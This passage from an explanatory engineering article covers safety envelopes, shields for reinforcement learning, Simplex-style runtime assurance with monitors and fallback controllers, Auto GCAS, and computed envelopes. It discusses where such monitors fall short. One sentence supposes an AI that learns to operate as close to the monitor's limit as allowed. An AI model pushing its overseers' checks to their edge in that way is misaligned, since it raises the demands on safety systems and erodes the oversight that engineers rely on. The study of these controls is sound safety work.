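A wider choice of emergency manoeuvres would make the rules less restrictive. Hasuo notes that RSS can reduce comfort, progress and fuel efficiency, and that the distance requirement is much weaker for a car allowed to swerve as well as brake. But Le Vine and colleagues point out that room in the next lane isn't guaranteed on a full motorway. The option to swerve is therefore least useful on crowded roads, where capacity matters most.

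### Learning with and without a shield

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct comparison, because researchers can train the same program with and without limits. The program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A *shield* is a monitor that uses a model of the program's surroundings to block unsafe actions. In the version that Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the program in state s may take any action in the set

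{a : risk(s, a) ≤ δ}

Here risk(s, a) is the probability that harm eventually follows if the program takes action a and then acts as safely as possible, and δ is the greatest risk the designers accept for an action. If no action passes, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

Pranger and Könighofer tested this in two small grid worlds, with five training runs for each setting. In one, the program had to cross slippery tiles beside lava to reach a goal. With δ set at 1% or 0.1%, it earned a high reward early and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other world, an opponent patrolled the grid, and the shield allowed no risk of capture. The shielded program soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low. The limit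 helped because the program no longer had to get caught to learn which moves were dangerous.

Other recent experiments point the same way:

- *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied programs that learn from recorded data. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded methods ended up about equally good. With small datasets, the shielded ones did better, because the others lacked the data to judge which actions were bad.
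- *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covered groups of agents that each see only part of their surroundings. Shields improved safety while preserving task performance or even raising it, but one of the two shields offered a better trade-off than the other.
- *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) moved from grids to continuous spaces and found that the shield did not lower the program's success rate in a navigation problem and a simulation with several agents.

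These tasks favour the shield. Both of Pranger and Könighofer's worlds penalise harm, and all four benchmarks in the offline study give every unsafe state a negative reward, so a program that avoids harm scores better by definition. The grid worlds also came with an exact model, which isn't available for a motorway, and the shielding software can so far handle only small sets of states.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured how much shields restrict a program's choices. MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A classical shield blocks any action that has even a tiny probability of leading to harm. In a simulated drone delivery task, a program that pursued its goal without regard for safety crashed with a probability of 91%. The classical shield reduced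 that probability to zero but allowed 16% of the program's choices. A shield that tolerated a 5% risk of a crash allowed about 26%, and one that tolerated a 20% risk allowed 74%. When the program was trained to act cautiously, the classical shield allowed 99% of its choices.

The most striking contrast was in a small corridor with a pit, where the classical shield permitted 2% of actions and a shield with a 20% risk limit permitted 96.8%. But without any shield, the program fell into the pit only 12.5% of the time, so it was already within the looser limit. Blocking an action also doesn't always reduce performance, since the replacement may work just as well.

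Tolerating some risk makes shields harder to design. A cap on the risk of each action does not cap the risk of the whole run, because small risks add up. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, one shield that capped risk this way let through every action of a program that failed 48% of the time. Heck and colleagues avoided this problem by building a shield from records of a program's past choices. Their method permits a new choice only if the worst case over everything permitted so far stays within the limit.

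They also proved that, once designers accept some risk, a shield sometimes cannot both guarantee the limit and leave every safe program alone. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right corridor. Each corridor has a safe route and a route that always ends in a crash, and the owners tolerate a crash in up to half of all runs. A robot that takes the bad route in only one corridor meets the limit, but one that takes it in both always crashes. If the shield permits the bad route in both corridors, it permits the robot that always crashes, and if it blocks the route in either one, it interferes with a robot that met the limit. Some loss is therefore unavoidable in such cases, even with a perfect model, because the shield has no information about what the program would have done in the other corridor. If no risk is tolerated, the conflict disappears, and the classical shield never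 blocks a program that is already safe.

### How uncertainty turns into lost performance

The objections that envelopes are hard to define and too restrictive are linked, because an envelope has to cover every danger its designers cannot rule out. In the capacity table, removing the limit on how hard the front car can brake widens the gap from 40.5 to 72.4 metres, and the lane loses about two-fifths of its capacity although nothing on the road has changed.

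Le Vine and colleagues calculated how uncertainty about brakes affects road capacity. They simulated two automated cars travelling at 113 km/h on a dry road, each with a braking rate drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 8.6 metres per second squared and a standard deviation of 0.20. From ten million draws, they worked out how large the gap had to be for a given chance of a crash if the front car made an emergency stop. For a chance of one in a million, the gap was 0.69 seconds and the lane could carry 4,108 cars an hour.

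A short formula gives nearly the same gap:

gap ≈ vt + z × √2 × σv² / (2a²)

Here t is the response time of 0.4 seconds, a is the average braking rate and σ is its standard deviation. The number z depends on the chance of a crash that the designers accept, and is about 4.75 for one in a million. The rear car travels the distance vt, about 12.5 metres, before it brakes. The other term, about 9 metres, allows for uncertainty about how well either car will brake. The factor √2 combines the uncertainties of the two cars.

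This second term grows in proportion to σ. If the uncertainty about the brakes doubled, the margin would grow from 9 to 18 metres and the flow would fall by about a quarter, to about 3,100 cars an hour. Tightening the accepted chance of a crash from one in ten thousand to one in a million reduces the flow by only 7%, so in this example poor knowledge of the brakes reduces the flow more than a safety target a hundred times stricter. The real uncertainty is certainly larger than 0.20, because Le Vine and colleagues left out differences in the make and age of the cars, the temperature of the brakes and the state of the tyres.

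Deciding which dangers to guard against affects performance even more. Le Vine and colleagues also considered a stricter reading of the law, under which the rear car must be able to stop for a stationary object that the car in front had hidden from view. At the same one-in-a-million risk, capacity drops from 4,108 to 1,367 cars an hour. Koopman and colleagues give a similar example from city streets. A child could always run out from behind a parked car, but traffic would never move if automated cars assumed that a child was behind every one.

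### Was the lost performance safe to use?

Defenders of envelopes can answer that part of the lost performance was never safe. On American roads, for example, the law generally requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. Le Vine and colleagues checked how often drivers do this, using recordings of vehicles on a motorway near the morning rush hour. Even assuming that drivers brake as hard as their cars allow, they were too close to the car in front 1.5% of the time if their reaction time was 0.5 seconds, and 49% of the time if it was 1.75 seconds. The human benchmark of 2,400 cars an hour therefore depends partly on gaps that break the rule. Drivers depart even further from the rule at night. To stop for a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road, they would have to stay below about 32 km/h, and hardly anyone does.

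Manufacturers may be unable to copy this behaviour. After a crash, a court can excuse a person's split-second misjudgement, but a car's software and sensor records would show that its makers chose the short gap deliberately.

However, the danger of the short gaps is a matter of degree. In a study of 5.4 million journeys by American drivers, only about one journey in a thousand included braking harder than 0.9 g. A driver who follows too closely will usually avoid a crash, and may think the time saved is worth the small risk. Whether an automated car should take the same risk depends on how much harm is acceptable, which the distance formula cannot determine.

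The reply also does not apply to every loss. The original RSS rule requires extra distance for a car that is not accelerating, and Hassanin and colleagues removed that extra distance without making the cars less safe. Similarly, the robot in the corridor that was within its limit loses a route it should have been allowed to use.

Sometimes a car can be both safer and more productive, as the shielded programs were. Automated cars react faster than people, so they can keep a shorter gap at the same risk. Le Vine and colleagues cite a 1998 calculation by Carbaugh and colleagues in which automated cars at 2,500 an hour per lane had 87% to 97% fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers at 1,600. In Le Vine and colleagues' own basic scenario, where each car can always stop if the one in front brakes, the maximum flow was 2,595 cars an hour, 8% above the maximum for human drivers. But the automated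 cars reached that maximum at 42 km/h, while human traffic reaches its maximum at 85 km/h. Large gains at motorway speed require passengers to accept that the car may brake at its physical limit at any moment, which restricts the cabin's layout and what passengers can do in it.

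## How does a fail-safe architecture answer the two objections?

A fail-safe architecture relies on a monitor and a fallback controller for safety, rather than on the AI. Engineers have to find the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe, instead of defining good behaviour for the AI. The AI may act freely while the system stays within those states. This answers both objections well when the system changes slowly or has a simple way out of danger, as a storage tank or a high-flying aircraft does. The answer is weaker for a car in traffic, where the monitor may need AI to perceive the road.

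### From Simplex to runtime assurance

The design began as a way to upgrade the software of a control system while it was running. New software may contain faults, so engineers kept a trusted controller ready to take over. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, describe the three parts of this design, known as the Simplex architecture:

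- The advanced controller normally runs the system. It performs well and may contain neural networks, but it is too complex for anyone to verify.
- The baseline controller is the fallback. Engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in a suitable state.
- The switching logic monitors the system and gives control to the baseline controller before the system leaves those suitable states.

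The suitable states form the *recoverable region*. Like the envelope of the following car, it leaves out states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but a collision is already unavoidable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate it with a car heading for a wall. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the braking rate, the car is recoverable only while

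v² ≤ 2bd

With 50 metres left and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the highest recoverable speed is about 24.5 metres per second (88 km/h).

Runtime assurance applies this design to any controller that engineers cannot fully verify, including an AI or a human operator. In a typical version, the control loop repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the state of the system.
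2. The AI proposes a command, and the fallback controller works out its own.
3. The monitor checks whether the system would still be in the recoverable region if the AI kept control for another cycle.
4. The switch passes on the AI's command if the answer is yes, and the fallback controller's command if it is no.

Designers must also decide when the AI gets control back. If the AI regains control as soon as the system re-enters the region, control can switch rapidly back and forth, which wears out machinery and jolts passengers. Many designs therefore keep the fallback controller in charge until the system meets a separate condition for returning control to the AI.

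F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in aircraft from the standards body ASTM International, allows for several fallback controllers side by side. An aircraft might have one for avoiding the ground, one for avoiding other aircraft and one for staying out of no-fly zones. Two of these dangers can arise at once, and Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers are still working out how best to combine the responses.

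The design is attractive because a safety proof needs no model of the AI. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues show this in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), using the RSS rules for following another car. The AI drives, the monitor checks the RSS distance, and the fallback controller brakes when the gap is about to become too small. The proof covers the braking, the movement of the cars and the moment of switching.

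They also put one fallback behind another, for a car that has to pull over and stop at a chosen place. One controller guarantees that the car gets there without a collision, as long as the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, a simpler controller takes over. It relies on a weaker assumption and guarantees only that the car avoids a collision, so the car may miss its stopping place.

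### Checking the AI's commands or the system's state

A monitor can check the AI's commands before the machine carries them out, or check their effects on the system afterwards. To check commands, engineers have to say in advance which ones are acceptable. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, point out that this is difficult if the monitor has no information about the inputs behind a command. For example, fully opening the valve that fills a tank is harmless when the tank is nearly empty but dangerous when it is nearly full. A fixed limit strict enough for a nearly full tank would needlessly slow the filling of a nearly empty one.

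A monitor that checks the system's state needs to measure only the level in the tank, and it lets the AI act freely until the last safe moment. But by then the AI has already brought the system close to danger, so the limit must leave enough time to detect the problem and correct it.

Suppose a tank overflows at a height H of 10 metres. Detecting that the level has reached the switch point and closing the inlet valve take a total time T of 4.5 seconds. Let r be the fastest rate at which the level can rise. If the tank may go on filling at that rate until the valve is shut, the highest safe switch point is

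s = H − rT

| Fastest rise | Rise before the valve is shut | Switch point | Share of the tank the AI can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.9 m | 9.1 m | 91% |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.25 m | 7.75 m | 78% |
| 1 m/s | 4.5 m | 5.5 m | 55% |
| 2 m/s | 9 m | 1 m | 10% |

Above about 2.2 metres per second, the tank can overflow even if the monitor acts while the tank is empty. At those speeds the over-constraint objection is decisive, though it hardly matters for the slow tank.

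The rate r has to be the fastest the equipment allows. If the AI normally fills the tank at 0.2 metres per second but could open the valve far enough to fill it at 2 metres per second, the switch point must be at 1 metre. Engineers can make most of the tank usable again by changing the equipment, without understanding the AI any better. A narrower pipe that limits the rise to 0.5 metres per second moves the switch point up to 7.75 metres. With the original pipe, cutting the total response time to 2 seconds would move it to 6 metres.

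### With and without a separate safety function

Winther and Fredriksen consider two ways to add an AI to a plant that already has a working control system. The two ways differ in whether the plant also has a safety function that works independently of its controls, as nuclear power stations do.

Where such a safety function exists, engineers do not change it. They add the AI and a monitor, and keep the old control logic as a fallback. If the AI performs badly, the monitor returns control to the old logic. If the plant still moves towards a dangerous state, the safety function shuts it down as before. An error by the AI may therefore interrupt production, but it does not cause an accident unless the safety function fails too, which is why Winther and Fredriksen call such an error a reliability problem. For the safety case, engineers mainly have to show that the new parts cannot interfere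 with the safety function.

Reliability still affects safety through the number of times the plant calls on its safety function. Roughly,

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on each demand

Suppose the safety function fails once in 10,000 demands. If the old controls trigger it once in ten years, the expected rate is one accident in 100,000 years. If an AI triggers it every month, the rate rises to one in about 830 years, even though the safety function is just as reliable. The monitor and the old control logic are there to keep such demands rare, and Winther and Fredriksen's argument is sound as long as demands stay rare.

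Other plants have no separate safety function, because the control logic itself keeps them safe. The monitor and the old logic then have to provide all the safety, and engineers must establish three claims:

1. The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds, and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The old control logic can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
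3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old control logic fail.

For the tank, the formula for the switch point supports the first claim. Years of safe operation under the old logic would not be enough to establish the second. During those years, the old logic was in charge all the time and could correct small deviations early, but as a fallback it takes over only when the plant is already near its limit. The third claim concerns anything the controllers share. For example, an AI could overload a common computer or wear out a valve by adjusting it constantly.

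Winther and Fredriksen prefer the design with a separate safety function, but consider the other one workable for many systems. They say the key question is how fast the system can change state, which is how the first and last rows of the tank's table differ. Both designs allow the AI to keep learning in service, because engineers treat it as a black box in the safety argument. But they have to build the monitor and document that the parts are independent.

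### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The best field evidence for runtime assurance comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which supervises human pilots and takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. Crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground cause 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*).

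The F-16's fallback controller has a single manoeuvre. It rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the predicted path meets the buffered terrain, the manoeuvre begins. The pilot gets control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

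In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked their requirements in an order that may seem surprising:

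1. Do no harm. For example, the system must not start the manoeuvre during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a part on which the system relies has failed. The pilot can also interrupt it.
2. Do not interfere. The system must stay inactive during landings, and the pilot can turn it off.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because a system can't protect pilots who dislike it enough to switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, a recovery when no collision was coming, would probably lead pilots to do that. The over-constraint objection therefore shaped the design from the start.

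In a 1995 study to decide how late the system should act, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and used the results to choose a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that remaining is not considered a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots who need to fly very low can choose a setting with smaller buffers and less protection.

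The test programme ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If the fly-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 560 fail. This is good evidence for a system that seldom has to act, though far from the one-in-a-billion standard for airliners.

The system entered service in 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, states that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from this kind of crash. These crashes account for three quarters of all F-16 deaths. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, reports that the head of the Israeli division of Lockheed Martin, another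 of the developers, said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Israel is about to install it on its own F-16s, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

These results show that a late and simple intervention can save lives without keeping the aircraft from doing its job. They transfer to AI only in part, because the ground does not move, the map is made in advance, and an aircraft can usually escape by climbing. Pilots also try hard not to hit the ground, so they rarely need the system. An AI that had learned to fly as close to the limit as the monitor allowed would need it far more often, and the formula for accidents per year shows why that matters. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, and that engineers still need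 some confidence in that controller to begin with.

### What engineers still have to define

Runtime assurance leaves less to define, but the monitor still needs a boundary. Three numbers were enough for the tank, and the designers of Auto GCAS had to describe only one manoeuvre and the shape of the land, rather than everything a fighter pilot might sensibly do.

The fallback controller and the switch can be hard to verify, even though the task is small. Maderbacher and colleagues criticise many earlier papers on Simplex for assuming that the fallback controller is verified and that the switch acts at the right moment. To prove either, engineers must work out every state the system could reach under the fallback controller, over unlimited time. The usual methods overestimate this set of states, and the errors accumulate. The region that engineers can prove safe is therefore smaller than the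 region that is actually safe, so the switch takes control from the AI when it doesn't need to.

Their example has two connected water tanks, neither of which may fill above 0.8 metres. Whenever the water in the right-hand tank drops below 0.12 metres, it must rise to at least 0.3 metres within 30 time units. A single maximum level cannot express this second rule, because whether a low level is acceptable depends on what the controller can do next. Maderbacher and colleagues regain some of the lost freedom by computing more safe states while the system runs.

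Fenn and colleagues, who work in aviation safety, accept that runtime assurance has worked well in aircraft but doubt that it transfers easily to AI. Aviation rules grade the rigour of software development from level A, the strictest, to level E. If the monitor and fallback have to meet level A, current practice makes three demands:

- The AI must itself reach at least level C.
- The monitor must correctly detect every way in which the AI can fail, under all operating conditions.
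- No failure of the AI may disable the monitor.

Engineers can probably meet the last demand by keeping the parts separate. Fenn and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can meet the other two. Many monitors meant to detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves built with machine learning, and a familiar-looking input can still cause an unexpected error. With several monitors and fallback controllers, the logic that chooses between them may become as hard to assure as the AI.

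Detecting every failure is hardest for a monitor that has to judge the AI's inputs or outputs. The tank's monitor can ignore the cause of a failure, because any failure that matters will raise the level in the tank. This defence works only if the monitor has a trustworthy gauge of its own. A level gauge or a satellite navigation receiver may qualify, but a self-driving car has no equally simple instrument for measuring a cyclist's intentions. The requirement for level C still applies, however good the monitor is.

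The architecture also still restricts the AI somewhat more than necessary. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car whose main system has correctly found a safe and efficient manoeuvre that would set off the emergency brakes, so the system has to choose a worse one. The AI therefore loses some freedom even when the monitor never intervenes, and a count of interventions would not include this loss.

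### How much should engineers trust the AI?

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to assurance. The *dependability* approach, which they favour, is to trust the AI as little as possible and rely on simpler systems around it. The *trustworthiness* approach is to try to assure the AI itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards.

Engineers have reason to minimise trust in a neural network because testing has limits and the network is difficult to understand. Minimising trust also has practical advantages. Hobbs and colleagues note that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it each time they change that controller. Engineers have long used similar methods to include commercial software of uncertain quality in critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby add that work on trustworthy AI often fails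 to assess realistically what harm is possible and how much confidence is needed to rule it out.

The case for assuring the AI itself is strongest where no simple guard is good enough. A car's emergency brakes, for example, act crudely and miss many kinds of accident. The fallback may also cause harm, as when a car stops in a dangerous place. In such cases passengers depend on the AI being right nearly all the time, whatever safeguards engineers build around it.

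Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches are needed and describe a spectrum between them. A designer's position on it depends on how much the safety case relies on the AI behaving well. They take nuclear power as a model for combining layers. The ordinary control system runs the plant efficiently. A limitation system steps in to keep the plant within its envelope while it continues to operate. A shutdown system, on which the safety argument mainly depends, stops the plant if the other two fail. Emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and the limitation system makes them rarer.

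A self-driving car could have similar layers. Suppose the main AI identifies an object on the road as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency system would detect only an obstacle and brake hard at the last second. A separate AI safety system, designed to be more cautious than the main one, could change lanes earlier in case the object is solid. The passengers would avoid an emergency stop, and nobody would have to prove that the cautious AI is always right.

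Bloomfield and Rushby give the cautious AI credit only for reducing the number of emergencies, and rest the main safety claim on the conventional backup. If two systems each failed once in 10,000 demands and their failures were independent, both would fail together only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby reject this calculation for AI perception because nobody can show that the failures are independent. Some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, so two AIs are likely to fail on the same ones.

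That division of labour makes sense when a conventional backup can handle the worst dangers. It answers the objections fully for the slow tank and almost fully for an aircraft above mapped terrain. For a car on an ordinary street, the backup covers too few kinds of accident, so the safety case has to rely partly on the AI's perception, whose reliability engineers cannot yet fully justify.

### Fail-safe plans in the EU AI Act

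Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A fallback controller is therefore one accepted way to comply, but the article does not require one.

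The article also requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in service to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. If the Act classed a plant's AI as high-risk, a plant that used Winther and Fredriksen's design to let the AI keep learning would have to meet this requirement even if the monitor kept every physical quantity within its limits.

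These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates, listed in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to Danish Standards, one reason for the delay was to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that set out how to meet the law's general requirements in practice.

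## Can the envelope be computed instead of written by hand?

An algorithm can compute a safety envelope if engineers give it a model of the system and a description of failure. If the model is correct and the calculation is exact, the envelope forbids only states from which failure can no longer be ruled out. But exact calculation is practical only for systems with a few variables. For larger systems, engineers use approximations, which either make the envelope more restrictive than necessary or weaken its guarantee of safety.

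### Finding the points of no return

Kalisiak and van de Panne, in *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes*, explain the idea with a rocket that can only move up and down and has limited thrust. The designers specify the failure, a crash. An algorithm then looks for states in which the rocket is still in the air but falling too fast for full thrust to slow it in time. The edge of this region consists of "points of no return", and the states on the safe side form the envelope.

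Mathematicians call the set of all states from which a system can avoid failure forever its *viability kernel*. From any state outside the kernel, the system will eventually fail whatever the controller does, so the kernel is the least restrictive safe envelope for a given model and definition of failure. It can be larger than the recoverable region of a fail-safe architecture, which contains only the states that one particular fallback controller can handle.

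Computing the envelope also leaves engineers with less to define. The designers of RSS had to find the formula for a safe following distance and prove it correct. With a suitable algorithm, they would have needed only to state that the cars must not touch and describe how the cars move. But that description would include the same uncertain numbers, such as how hard the car in front can brake.

### Reachability analysis

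Engineers can compute an envelope with reachability analysis, which finds the states a system could reach. They supply a model of the system's motion, the limits on its controls and on disturbances such as wind, the failure states and a time horizon. The algorithm works backwards from the failure states to find every state from which the worst disturbance could force the system to fail within the time horizon. The remaining states are the envelope.

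*ConDR* (2026) uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which gives each state a value. This value is usually the closest the system will come to failure if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. A negative value means the controller cannot guarantee safety.

Take again the car heading for a wall, at distance d and speed v, with braking rate b. The closest it will come to the wall is the distance left after full braking:

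h = d − v²/(2b)

The car is safe while h ≥ 0. If b is 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) needs 40 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the wall, h is 20 metres.

For the wall, one line of algebra gives the value of every state. For most systems, a computer has to calculate the values on a grid, which grows steeply with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the car's distance and speed need 10,000 points. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions make six variables, which need a trillion points, and including its tilt would add more. The computer must also repeat the calculation whenever the obstacles change. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) points out that this is impractical while a robot is operating.

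### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns an envelope into a limit on the controller's next command. Engineers supply a model and a function h that is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. They then require that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that they choose. Far from the edge h is large, so the system may approach the edge quickly. At the edge h is zero and may not fall any further.

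For the car and the wall, let a be the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The limit on a follows in three steps:

1. The distance d changes at the rate −v, because the car is approaching the wall.
2. The braking distance v²/(2b) changes at the rate va/b, so dh/dt = −v − va/b.
3. The requirement becomes −v − va/b ≥ −αh. Dividing by v and rearranging gives

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With the car at 20 metres per second and 60 metres from the wall, the choice of α makes a large difference:

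| α (per second) | αh/v | Greatest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 m/s² (the car must brake) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 m/s² |
| 4 | 4 | 15 m/s² (more than an ordinary car can manage) |

If the AI requests an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a filter with α = 1 reduces it to zero, and a filter with α = 2 lets it through. The edge of the envelope is the same in both cases, because the formula requires full braking when h reaches zero, whatever the value of α. The value of α only determines how early the filter starts to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a choice between a gradual correction well inside the envelope and an abrupt one near its edge. The gradual correction is more comfortable but gives the AI less freedom. With α = 0.5, a car that still has 20 metres to spare must already brake at half strength.

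The filter passes on the permitted command closest to the one the AI proposed, and this version of the method needs no separate fallback controller. But someone has to find h first. The distance d alone would not work as h, although it is positive until the crash. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the requirement would set no limit on the accelerator. Every state inside the envelope must also have a permitted command that the machine can carry out.

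Engineers often settle for a smaller set whose safety they can prove. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, a weight on a damped spring must keep its position and speed between −1 and 1. A standard technique from control theory yields an elliptical safe set that covers about 69% of the square these limits form. Some states outside the ellipse are also safe, but the filter forbids them.

### Shields computed from logical rules

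Software can also compute the shields that block unsafe actions in reinforcement learning. Maderbacher and colleagues note that, for systems that move in separate steps, it can do this from a model and a logical rule, using techniques from model checking and game theory.

A simplified version of the wall shows how. Suppose a car has f free cells in front of it and a speed of k cells per step. At each step it can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and it then moves that many cells. The rule is that it must never hit the wall. The program proceeds as follows:

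1. It marks every state in which all choices hit the wall at once. One example is speed 2 with no free cells, because even after braking the car moves one cell.
2. It marks every state in which all choices lead to a crash or to a marked state. A car at speed 3 with two free cells can avoid a crash on this step, but only by braking to speed 2 with no free cells left.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds nothing new to mark.

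The unmarked states are the envelope. A car at speed k needs k(k − 1)/2 free cells, which is three at speed 3 and six at speed 4. The shield blocks only the choices that lead out of the envelope. At speed 3 with six free cells, the car may keep its speed but not accelerate. If a pedestrian can also move, the program marks a state when the pedestrian has a move that defeats every choice the car has.

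Logical rules can also describe behaviour over time. Maderbacher and colleagues tested their version of the Simplex architecture on a simulated racing car that may drive onto the kerbs of the track but must leave them within two time units. Their software starts a clock when the car touches a kerb and treats a reading above two as a failure. This turns a rule about time into a rule about states, but it adds the clock as another variable.

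No algorithm can decide in every case whether a machine that combines continuous motion with sudden switches can reach a failure state. Tools therefore overestimate the set of states the machine can reach, which is why Maderbacher and colleagues had to enlarge their safe region while the car was driving. When the AI tried to leave the region, the software tried to prove that the fallback controller could handle the new state. If the proof succeeded, the software added that state to the region.

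The first region took a desktop computer about 20 minutes to calculate, and each later proof took less than a second. Adding states in small blocks required 2,945 extensions, and the fallback controller took over 123 times. Blocks four times as wide in each dimension required only 803 extensions, but the fallback controller took over 268 times. A larger block is more likely to include an unsafe state, which makes the proof fail for the whole block. The simulated car could change speed instantly, which made the calculation easier than it would be for a real car.

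### Fallback plans checked on the road

Engineers can avoid mapping every state in advance by having software check only the state the system is about to enter. The software simulates a fallback manoeuvre from that state to see whether it ends safely, as Auto GCAS does when it predicts a fighter's pull-up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this is usually feasible even for complex systems, and if the surroundings change, only the numbers in the simulation need updating. The prediction becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer.

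Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, applied this idea to cars under the name *fail-safe motion planning*. The software needs a map, the measured positions and speeds of other road users, and a proposed path. It returns a path that the car may follow:

1. A planner, which may use machine learning, proposes a path for the next few seconds.
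2. The software calculates every place that other road users could occupy if they moved in any legal way.
3. It looks for an escape path that branches off the proposed one, avoids all those places and ends in a safe state.
4. If it finds an escape, the car may follow the proposed path as far as the branching point. If it finds none, the car takes the escape from the previous round.

The car therefore always has one verified escape, and nobody has to trust the planner. The software also does not have to predict which legal manoeuvre another driver will choose.

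An escape path must end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, because a car can avoid collisions for five seconds and still end up where a collision in the sixth is unavoidable. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff define an *invariably safe set*. A state belongs to the set if a collision-free path leads from it to another state in the set. Because this definition is circular, they start with a car standing behind a stopped vehicle and work backwards.

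Calculating the full set takes too long in traffic, so Pek and Althoff use a slightly smaller one. It contains the states in which the car has enough room to brake behind the vehicle in front, or to swerve into another lane and be safe there. The calculation time grows only in proportion to the number of road users.

In one of Pek and Althoff's examples, a car has two possible paths for overtaking. Neither causes a collision during the 3.5 seconds that the plan covers. The first ends at 10.3 metres per second, and the second ends at 11.1 metres per second and 2.7 metres further on. Only the slower path ends in the safe set, because after the faster one the car might be unable to stop behind the next vehicle. The calculation took less than 0.3 milliseconds. Pek and Althoff also computed an outer limit for the true safe set, and their set was never more than 3.1 metres short of it, so in this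 scene the approximation ruled out at most about a car's length of safe road.

### Tests of fail-safe motion planning

Pek installed the software in a BMW 7 Series and carried out 127 experiments on a closed track. The car stayed safe even with a planner that ignored obstacles at random. He also applied the method to recorded traffic in the Munich area. At one junction, the car completed a left turn safely even though its planner ignored all other traffic. The software made the car brake at up to 6 metres per second squared and wait for less than two seconds.

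To measure how cautious the method is, Pek recorded a person driving a 17-kilometre commuter route and later checked the driving with the software. He treated the driver's current steering and acceleration as the plan. During the drive with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes, the software made 6,157 checks and found no new escape in 101 of them, or 1.6%. He then examined each case:

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Was an intervention justified? |
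|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Yes |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | No |
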